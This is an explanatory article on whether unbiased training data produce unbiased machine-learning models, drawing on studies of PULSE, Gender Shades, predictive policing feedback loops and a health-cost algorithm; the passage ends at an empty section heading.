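# Does an unbiased dataset make an unbiased model?

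## What does it mean to call a dataset or a model unbiased?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A bank that wants to predict who will repay a loan can collect records of past borrowers and use an algorithm to find patterns that distinguish those who repaid from those who did not. The result is a model that makes predictions about new applicants. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets credit, a job interview or release before trial, and researchers have repeatedly found that the models make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. A common explanation is that biased data make a biased model, and many people conclude that unbiased data would make an unbiased one. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "unbiased" means, and the word has several meanings for datasets and several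 more for models.

### How a model learns from examples

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a lender to illustrate supervised learning, the kind of machine learning in which every example comes with its answer. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 people, each of whom is a case. A case's features are the information the model receives about it, such as income, occupation and debt history. Its label is the recorded answer, here whether the person paid back an earlier loan. The lender might use 600 cases to train the model, 100 to choose between versions of it (the validation set) and 300 to test the chosen version.

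The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training it requires a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the label. With squared error, for instance, a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for someone who repaid (label 1) and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 for someone who defaulted (label 0). The training algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the average loss over the 600 training cases as low as it can. The lender keeps the 300 test cases out of training, so that the results on them show how well the model predicts for people who weren't in the training data. The model usually gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender chooses the threshold above which an applicant is approved.

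The loss is an average over cases, so a group with few cases has little weight in it. The test cases usually come from the same collection as the training cases and share its faults. If the records wrongly list someone as a defaulter, a model that repeats the mistake is counted as correct. A high average score can also mean very little. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a model that is almost always correct because it predicts, for each person, no fatal traffic accident next year.

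### Three senses of "bias"

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used a computer to analyze the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found that AI researchers have no common understanding of the word "bias". Some of the literature treats bias as something to adjust. Distinguishing three senses of the word clears up most of the confusion.

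In statistics, bias is systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one whose readings vary randomly around the true weight is only noisy. Averaging a hundred readings evens out the noise but leaves the two-kilo error. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) points out that, strictly speaking, statisticians apply the term to a method of estimation, not to data. People also use the term more loosely, calling data biased when the sample or the measurements lead systematically away from the truth.

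Inductive bias, a different sense of the word, is the set of assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer one pattern over others that fit the data equally well. No method can learn from examples without it. Suppose a method must answer a yes-or-no question about an applicant unlike anyone in the records. For every rule that fits all the records and answers yes, another fits them equally well and answers no, so the method needs some other basis for choosing. Dietterich and Kong made this point in 1995, in a passage that Jarrahi and colleagues quote. They noted that without any bias, every possible function remains a candidate, and together these functions make every future outcome equally likely. The method's preference can also be wrong. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a method that considers only straight lines, y = Ax + B, when the true relationship is y =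 x². Such a method cannot learn the true relationship, however much data it has.

In the news, bias usually means an unfair difference between groups, but official definitions are broader. The international standard cited in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) defines bias as "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which includes fair differences. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2025) argue that the broad definition is right because systems should treat some people differently. A financial questionnaire that asks American citizens about their green cards, for example, ignores a difference that matters. They also stress that a system can be biased in one sense but not in another. For example, a model can be accurate but unfair, or equally inaccurate for everyone.

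Unfair differences in a model's output can come from systematic error in the data, but also from inductive bias, the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to generalize from data. The claim that clean data cure bias covers only the first source, so removing the error from the data may not remove the unfairness from the model.

### Four things "unbiased dataset" can mean

People who ask for an unbiased dataset may want any of four things. A representative dataset contains cases in the same proportions as the population where the model will be used. A balanced dataset has equal numbers of cases from each group, or from each group within each label. A correctly labelled dataset records the true answer for each case. In a dataset with no association between group and label, knowing someone's group doesn't help predict the recorded answer.

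Suppose that 80% of a hypothetical lender's applicants belong to group A and 20% to group B, and that 60% of A and 40% of B repay. The top row of the table shows a sample of 1,000 applicants that matches these proportions, and the other three rows show attempts to make the sample less "biased".

| Dataset | Group A: repaid / did not | Group B: repaid / did not | Representative | Balanced | Correctly labelled | No association |
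|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful sample | 480 / 320 | 80 / 120 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Same number from each group | 120 / 80 | 80 / 120 | no | by group | yes | no |
| Same number from each group within each label | 80 / 120 | 80 / 120 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Faithful sample with 40 defaulters in B relabelled | 480 / 320 | 120 / 80 | in group sizes only | no | no | yes |

No row has "yes" in every column, and none could for this population. If the two groups repay at different rates, a sample that is both representative and correctly labelled must show the difference. Removing the association between group and repayment means giving up either the true proportions or the true labels.

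Whether a bias should be removed is more a moral question than a statistical one. Mitchell and colleagues divide "biased data" into statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by poor sampling or poor measurement. Societal bias is an injustice in the world that accurate data record. They write that if we could measure crime perfectly, the data would be free of statistical bias but not of societal bias, because crime rates, and even the definition of crime, reflect the society that produced them.

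### Three measures of a model's fairness

The same problem arises for models. Here, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome (1 if the person repays), S is the model's score, and Ŷ is the yes-or-no prediction the lender gets by applying a threshold to S. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many published fairness definitions to three basic ones.

- Equal average prediction (independence, or demographic parity). The model says yes to the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. For scores, the average of S is the same in every group.
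- Equal error rates (separation, or equalized odds). Among people who would repay, the model wrongly refuses the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it wrongly accepts the same share. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Equal meaning of a score (sufficiency). Among people with the same score, the same share of each group repays: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every a. If that share also equals s, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, the model is calibrated.

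A model can meet one of these measures and fail another. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A the score 0.6 and everyone in group B the score 0.4. It is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of A and 40% of B would repay. But with a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all 800 people in A and rejects everyone in B, including the 80 who would have repaid. Barocas and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy any one of the measures and still be blatantly unfair. A model that predicts every outcome correctly makes no errors in either group, but it accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, so it fails on equal average prediction. When base rates (the shares for whom the outcome is true) differ, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect model to meet all three measures at once.

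"Does an unbiased dataset make an unbiased model?" is therefore several questions, because "unbiased dataset" has four possible meanings and "unbiased model" has at least three. Some combinations have an easy answer. For example, a representative, correctly labelled dataset gives no reason to expect equal average predictions across groups if the groups actually differ.

### Who makes the claim: the dispute over PULSE

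The weak form of the claim is that biased data produce biased models, which hardly anyone disputes. The strong form is that biased data are the only cause of biased models, or nearly the only one, so clean data would fix the problem. The weak form does not imply the strong one, because models could also be biased for other reasons.

Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, came close to the strong form in June 2020 when he told VentureBeat that AI bias is generally the result of biased data. Days later, a public argument broke out over PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a heavily pixelated face into a sharp one (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). The lost detail cannot be recovered, so PULSE searches the output of StyleGAN, an image generator that Nvidia researchers had trained on portraits from Flickr, for a realistic face that matches the input when shrunk to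 the same size. Many faces match. When someone fed in a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, PULSE returned a white man.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun added that the generator's training photographs showed mainly white people, and that the exact same system trained on data from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, replied, as Synced (2020) reported, "I'm sick of this framing. Tired of it", and in a later tweet, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." Gebru's objection went beyond algorithms. In a conference tutorial that month, quoted by VentureBeat, Gebru had argued that fairness is also about society, and that engineers cannot shy away from that.

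The tweets that The Gradient collected show LeCun taking a narrower position than the strong form that retellings often attribute to LeCun. LeCun replied that the first tweet had deliberately left out the word "only", and listed five causes of societal bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. LeCun still held that the bias in PULSE clearly came from the data. LeCun also maintained that data are the primary source of bias in modern systems, because deep learning works from raw input and so needs few hand-designed features. The most efficient remedy, in LeCun's view, is to equalise how often each category appears in training. Charles Isbell, a machine-learning researcher, countered that learning algorithms have inductive biases beyond anything in the data, and Yoav Goldberg, who works on language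 processing, added that systems often amplify a small bias in their data.

For PULSE, "unbiased data" could mean data that matches a population or data that is balanced. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) relayed the objection that a dataset faithful to the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white, and that a model trained on it would still do better on white faces. LeCun's remedy was balanced data, which would not match that population.

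The factual part of the quarrel could be tested. To find the cause, Menon and colleagues changed the region that PULSE searches and tried many random starting points. Neither seemed to matter, so they pointed to the generator, citing an outside analysis which found that 72.6% of the faces it generated were White. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same generator and the same Obama picture by changing the search. He cautioned to The Verge that a few samples prove little.

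In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) avoided the difficulty of racial categories by using pets. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats and gave PULSE blurred pictures of both. PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. Reversing the proportions reversed the errors, which closely matches LeCun's Senegal prediction. A different search method, using the same dog-heavy generator, made errors on 70 cats (56%) and 59 dogs (12%). Cats still did worse, but the errors were much less lopsided, with no change to the data.

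They explain this with probability. Suppose a cat, when blurred, is twice as likely as a dog to produce a certain picture, but dogs are four times as common in the dataset. The weights are then 0.8 × 1 for dog and 0.2 × 2 for cat, so the chance that the picture came from a dog is 0.8 / 1.2, or two thirds. A method that always returns the likelier answer returns a dog. If no other picture favors cat more strongly than this one, the method returns a dog every time, and its output contains no cats even though they make up 20% of the dataset. The method that did better samples answers in proportion to their probability, so it would return a cat for this picture one time in three.

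The most direct test came later, in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (2024). Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on a face dataset with seven roughly equal racial categories and once on a subset of it that was more than 80% White. Balanced training improved every method on the researchers' fairness scores, but by very different amounts. The share of faces that came back in the wrong racial category fell from 68% to 36% for one method and only from 65% to 59% for PULSE, which scored worst of the five on fairness after balanced training. No method passed a statistical test for equal treatment. The researchers also gave PULSE inputs so blurred that they held no information about race. After balanced training, it produced no White faces from these inputs, and a race classifier labelled almost all of the faces Southeast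 Asian or Latino Hispanic. The balanced dataset was about four times the size of the skewed one, which may account for some of the improvement, and the classifier that supplied the race labels was imperfect. Neither caveat explains why PULSE stayed so skewed after balanced training when other methods did not.

As LeCun argued, the data determined the direction of PULSE's errors, but the critics were right that the method determined their size. Balancing the data moved the skew to other groups without removing it.

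### Seven places where harm can start

Suresh and Guttag also mention LeCun's tweet. They object that it treats data as a fixed object, not that it was false. They argue that data are the product of a long chain of human choices, and that more choices follow once the data exist. They divide this chain into seven sources of harm, which can overlap.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
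| Historical bias | The data are accurate, and the world they describe is unjust | Numerical representations of words link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few cases of some kind | About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, come from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a worse one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes |
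| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General language tools misread the hashtags and song lyrics in posts by gang-involved youth in Chicago |
| Learning bias | Choices in training widen gaps between groups | Compressing a model costs most accuracy on rare kinds of case |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks |
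| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built for | Courts use scores for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

Learning bias is the category that conflicts most directly with the strong claim. It draws on the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that a model's design is never neutral. The scheme is also useful for deciding what to do about data. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. A researcher's model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men, so she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds more women to the data, but this doesn't help because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new records are labeled the same way.

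## How does the way data are collected bias a model?

The hospital researcher's model improved when she added women because her original records had too few of them. People collecting data can create gaps like this by missing a group altogether or reaching only a few of its members. They may also learn the outcome only for people someone has already selected. Once a model is in use, its own decisions can also determine which cases enter its next training set. In all of these situations, the dataset can be misleading even if every record is true.

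### Missing and scarce groups

A dataset can leave out a group without anyone intending it. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) explain in *Gender Shades* that researchers often build face datasets by running a face detector over a large collection of photographs and keeping the faces it finds. If the detector tends to miss a certain kind of face, the dataset will have few faces of that kind. Test data can have gaps too. A US government test of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity. None of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so failing on faces from those regions would not have lowered a program's score.

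When a group is missing from the training data, a model still makes predictions about its members by applying the patterns it learned from everyone else. This works only if the missing group follows the same patterns, which the training data can't show.

When a dataset contains few examples of a group, the model's evidence about that group is noisy and has little weight in the average loss. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) says this can happen even in a representative sample, because a minority that behaves differently from the majority supplies proportionally fewer examples of its behavior.

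If the collector knows the true proportions, the standard fix is to reweight the sample, giving each case a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. In the hypothetical lender example, 80% of applicants are in group A, of whom 60% repay, and 20% are in group B, of whom 40% repay. Suppose the lender's sample has 950 people from A and only 50 from B. The weights are 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, for A and 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 for B. The estimated repayment rate is 59% without the weights and 56%, the correct figure, with them. In training, the lender multiplies each person's loss by their weight, so the 50 people from B count as much as 200.

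Weighting the 50 people from B adds no information about B. Even after weighting, an estimate of B's repayment rate from 50 people is typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 people. If the 50 are unusual members of B, say because they all live near a branch of the bank, weighting makes them count four times as much. If the sample has nobody from B, the weight is 0.20 / 0, which is undefined, so the lender has to collect new data or assume that B resembles A.

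### Gender Shades and later tests of face recognition

Gender Shades provides the best-known evidence of uneven performance across groups. Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets had few dark-skinned women, so they assembled official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. The table gives the error rates.

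| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the problem isn't visible in the overall figures. Among the 437 South Africans, whose pictures were consistent in pose and lighting, the programs made errors on 24% to 36% of darker women and on almost none of the lighter people. The sharper photographs that the European parliaments tended to publish therefore don't fully explain the differences.

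The study could not prove that unrepresentative training data cause unequal errors, though people often cite it as proof. The companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but they could not check this.

Later tests have mostly examined face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The program computes a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2019 that error rates differed between groups in many but not all of the programs it tested, and that the gaps were much larger for false matches than for missed matches. NIST's current summary, *FRTE Demographics*, attributes missed matches largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures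 of dark-skinned people. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, because pairs of strangers from some groups get higher similarity scores than pairs from others. NIST names underrepresentation in the training data as one possible reason.

Accuracy has improved greatly, but gaps remain. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database. At a low threshold, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for black people and 9.9% for black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database. The threshold also matters. In an earlier British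 test of live face recognition, differences by race, age and gender were statistically insignificant when police set the threshold at 0.6 or above, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy noted. In *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists lists unbalanced training data as one of several causes of the remaining gaps, and expects that developers can reduce the gaps in the near term but not eliminate them.

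### Selective labels

A dataset can include every group in the right proportion and still lack the outcomes that matter. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, and an employer only learns how well people work if it hires them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

Suppose 100 loan applicants look identical on paper. Fifty of them make a good impression at an interview, and 80% of those would repay. Of the 50 who make a poor impression, 40% would repay. The loan officer lends only to those who make a good impression, and nobody records the impression. The bank's files contain repayment records for 50 borrowers, 40 of whom repaid. A model trained on these files predicts an 80% chance of repayment for any applicant with the same paperwork, although the true figure for the 100 applicants is 60%. Testing the model on the bank's files won't expose the error, because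 the test cases are also people who impressed the officer, and 80% of them repaid. Reweighting the records won't correct it either, because the bank has no repayment record for anyone it turned away.

### Feedback loops

When a model takes over the decision, it also selects its future training data. Predictive policing is the most closely studied example. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared drug crime recorded by the police in Oakland, California, with an estimate of actual drug use. They estimated use by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

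Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, on the Oakland records for each day of 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted black residents with extra patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find 20% more crime wherever they go, and added those crimes to the records. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

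The 20% was an assumption, and critics objected to the comparison with drug use because people don't always take drugs at home. PredPol also did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study looked at drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. More importantly, Lum replied that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimate of drug use. Even if a police department started with representative records, acting on the forecasts would make the later records unrepresentative.

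*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a mathematical model with one officer, two districts, and an urn of balls in two colors, one color for each district. Each morning the officer draws a ball to decide which district to visit, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at the true rate of the district visited, so every entry in the records is correct.

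If the districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random, and its odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each color, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is worse. Suppose officers find crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. The chance that the next new ball belongs to B is

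n_B × 0.11 / (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for each district. The formula depends on how often the officer goes to B as well as on B's crime rate. Once B has 60% of the balls, it receives about 62% of the new ones, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols.

They also simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have gone to the busier district 56.7% of the time, but in the simulation that share moved toward 100%. Reports from residents partly correct this, because residents can report crimes whether or not police are nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report at the true rate, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the busier district about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%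 but still too high.

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles reweighting. If officers spend 90% of their days in district A and 10% in B, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, the two districts then contribute equally to the records: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the crime rate from A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from B. In simulations with PredPol's own algorithm, this filter brought the forecasts back to roughly the correct proportions, although they remained noisy. The remedy assumes that police find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. Like any reweighting, it also can't recover information about places where no data are collected.

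A trial with real police produced less alarming results than the simulations. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Brantingham and Mohler helped develop the algorithm behind PredPol. Each day, either the algorithm or a human analyst chose the 20 small target areas on the officers' maps. The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled in the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise significantly in any division.

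The trial forecast burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, so the urn model would predict a weaker feedback loop. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts rather than an unbiased standard, and could not show whether arrests under both were biased. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if police feed such a system data on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue.

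### Does bias in always mean bias out?

Predictive policing fits the slogan "bias in, bias out", but biased decisions can also have the opposite effect on a model. Suppose there are 1,000 drivers in group A and 1,000 in group B, all alike in the features that police record. Police search 100 drivers from A and find contraband on 40. They are more suspicious of B, so they search 300 drivers from that group and find contraband on 60. A developer could train three different models on the data from these same searches.

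| What the model learns to predict | Training cases | Group A | Group B | B's predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | Searched drivers | 40 / 100 = 40% | 60 / 300 = 20% | Half of A's |
| Whether police search the driver | All drivers | 100 / 1,000 = 10% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | Three times A's |
| Whether police search and find contraband | All drivers | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | One and a half times A's |

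*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) calls the result in the top row bias reversal. In the paper's model, an officer estimates each person's chance of carrying contraband from the recorded features and unrecorded ones, such as nervous behavior. The officer searches a member of group A if the estimate is at least c, the cost of a search, and a member of group B if it is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officer's bias. As τ rises, the officer searches people in B who look less suspicious, and the share of those searches that succeed falls. In the example, fair officers might have searched only the 100 most suspicious drivers in B and found contraband on 40. In that case, the bias added 200 searches with 20 finds, which lowered B's rate from 40% to 20%.

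Rambachan and Roth prove that when the police's bias against group B (τ) rises, a model trained on what their searches find never rates B as riskier, and its predictions for group A stay the same. The theorem compares more biased police with less biased ones, so it doesn't guarantee that B will score below A. The reversal also happens when bias produces fewer records about a group. A manager who demands more of applicants from B will hire only the strongest of them, and a model trained on employees' performance will then overrate B's applicants. The manager's bias makes these predictions less accurate, but in B's favor.

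The result depends on several conditions. The developer must train only on cases with a known outcome, and outcomes must be recorded honestly, so officers can't plant evidence on B or ignore it on A. The decision-maker must apply a different threshold to B and use information that nobody records. Without such information, drivers with the same recorded features would all look equally suspicious, and searching more of them would not change the success rate. Rambachan and Roth note that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may have different effects. The model's inputs must also include each person's group or features that reveal it. If they include neither, the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

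To illustrate the result, Rambachan and Roth used New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information and simulated police with different amounts of bias. As bias against African Americans rose, a model trained on finds among searched people placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while models trained on searches, or on searches and finds together, placed more there. Because the simulated officers followed the threshold rule by design, the simulation confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real officers discriminate in this way.

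The bottom row of the table also explains why Lum and Isaac found the opposite of a reversal. PredPol counts recorded crimes, so it treats a street where nobody patrols or complains as having no crime. This brings the patrols' bias into the model, even if every recorded crime took place. How developers choose what to predict therefore matters as much as whom the police search.

### How much harm does underrepresentation do?

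Most of these studies involve one application each, but Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared different kinds of data bias across seven datasets in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (Ital-IA conference, 2025). They removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data, and in separate runs changed some of the group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. The full version, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), describes the setup in detail.

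The table shows the gap in true positive rates. With income, for example, this is the share of high-earning men whom the model correctly identifies minus the same share for women. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap with the full training data.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Full data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favorable labels flipped |
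|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21* | 0.21* |
| High income, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29* | 0.43* |
| No reoffending, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Low violent crime, non-white communities | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Good credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
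| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06* | 0.09* |
| Skin tumors, people with very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16* |

Removing 80% of the group made no significant difference in any row. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly in two rows and narrowed it in one. For women's income, flipping a fifth of the favorable labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. In six of the eight rows, leaving the group out gave a slightly smaller gap than including it with a fifth of the labels wrong, although most of these differences were well within the variation between runs.

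A likely explanation is that Ceccon and colleagues did not give the models group membership as a feature. A model trained only on men applies what it learned about education or working hours to women too. It loses little by doing so if those features mean much the same for both sexes. Faces are different because the appearance a model has to learn varies with the group.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect in the credit and violent-crime datasets because the results varied so much between runs. The test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept any errors in the original labels. The large gaps in the "full data" column show that the models were unfair even when the data included everyone.

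Ceccon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend that developers prioritise testing over training when allocating scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups. This is because a few hundred extra training cases may change little, but without such cases in the test set, developers can't tell how the model treats the group.

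## How does bias enter through the labels?

In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, mislabeling a fifth of a group's favorable cases did more damage than removing most of the group from the data. Labels can go wrong in two main ways. Developers may record a substitute for what they care about, such as arrests instead of crimes, or the people who assign the labels may judge some groups differently from others. Either way, the model learns the error as if it were the truth, and collecting more data with the same kind of label won't help.

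### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programs that give patients with complex health needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, these tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, though outsiders can rarely look inside a commercial algorithm.

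The algorithm's features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The developers deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. The hospital asked doctors to consider the program for other patients above the 55th percentile.

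In a study of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

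As a predictor of cost, however, the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A given score therefore indicated about the same cost for both groups, but not the same level of illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

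Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and child care, and that distrust and discrimination also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that correctly predicts these costs must underrate how ill Black patients are.

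To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models the same way, without using race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

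| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. A developer who compared the three models only on accuracy would see little reason to worry about which to choose, because all three were reasonably good at predicting which patients would be expensive and which would be ill.

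Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same patients, features and training process but used a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

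The cost records could be completely accurate and still be the wrong labels for a model of illness. Cost was an understandable choice, though, because one aim of the program was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed, and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits. If some of their conditions went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the researchers measured.

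### Why ordinary tests miss a bad proxy

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) formally defines an unbiased proxy. When the proxy is a consequence of the true outcome, as cost is of illness, it is unbiased if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the proxy once we know the true outcome. Cost fails this condition because race still helps predict a patient's cost when we already know how ill the patient is.

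A biased proxy can make a sensible fix harmful. Suppose a cost model without race as a feature overestimates the costs of Black patients. Its developers add race, and the model learns that Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, so it lowers their scores. The model now predicts cost more accurately and is better calibrated to cost for each group, but Black patients have to be even sicker than before to get into the program. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that improving fairness on a biased proxy, for example by fitting a separate model to each group, can directly create unfairness on the true outcome.

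A second proxy can expose the problem, as the laboratory tests did for the health algorithm. If the second proxy is an unbiased consequence of the true outcome, and people with the same score differ by group on that proxy, they must also differ by group on the true outcome. But a very noisy second proxy could show no difference between the groups even if there is one. Developers also can't test whether the second proxy is unbiased by comparing it with the true outcome, which nobody has recorded, so they need to know how the measurements were produced.

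### How developers end up with a proxy

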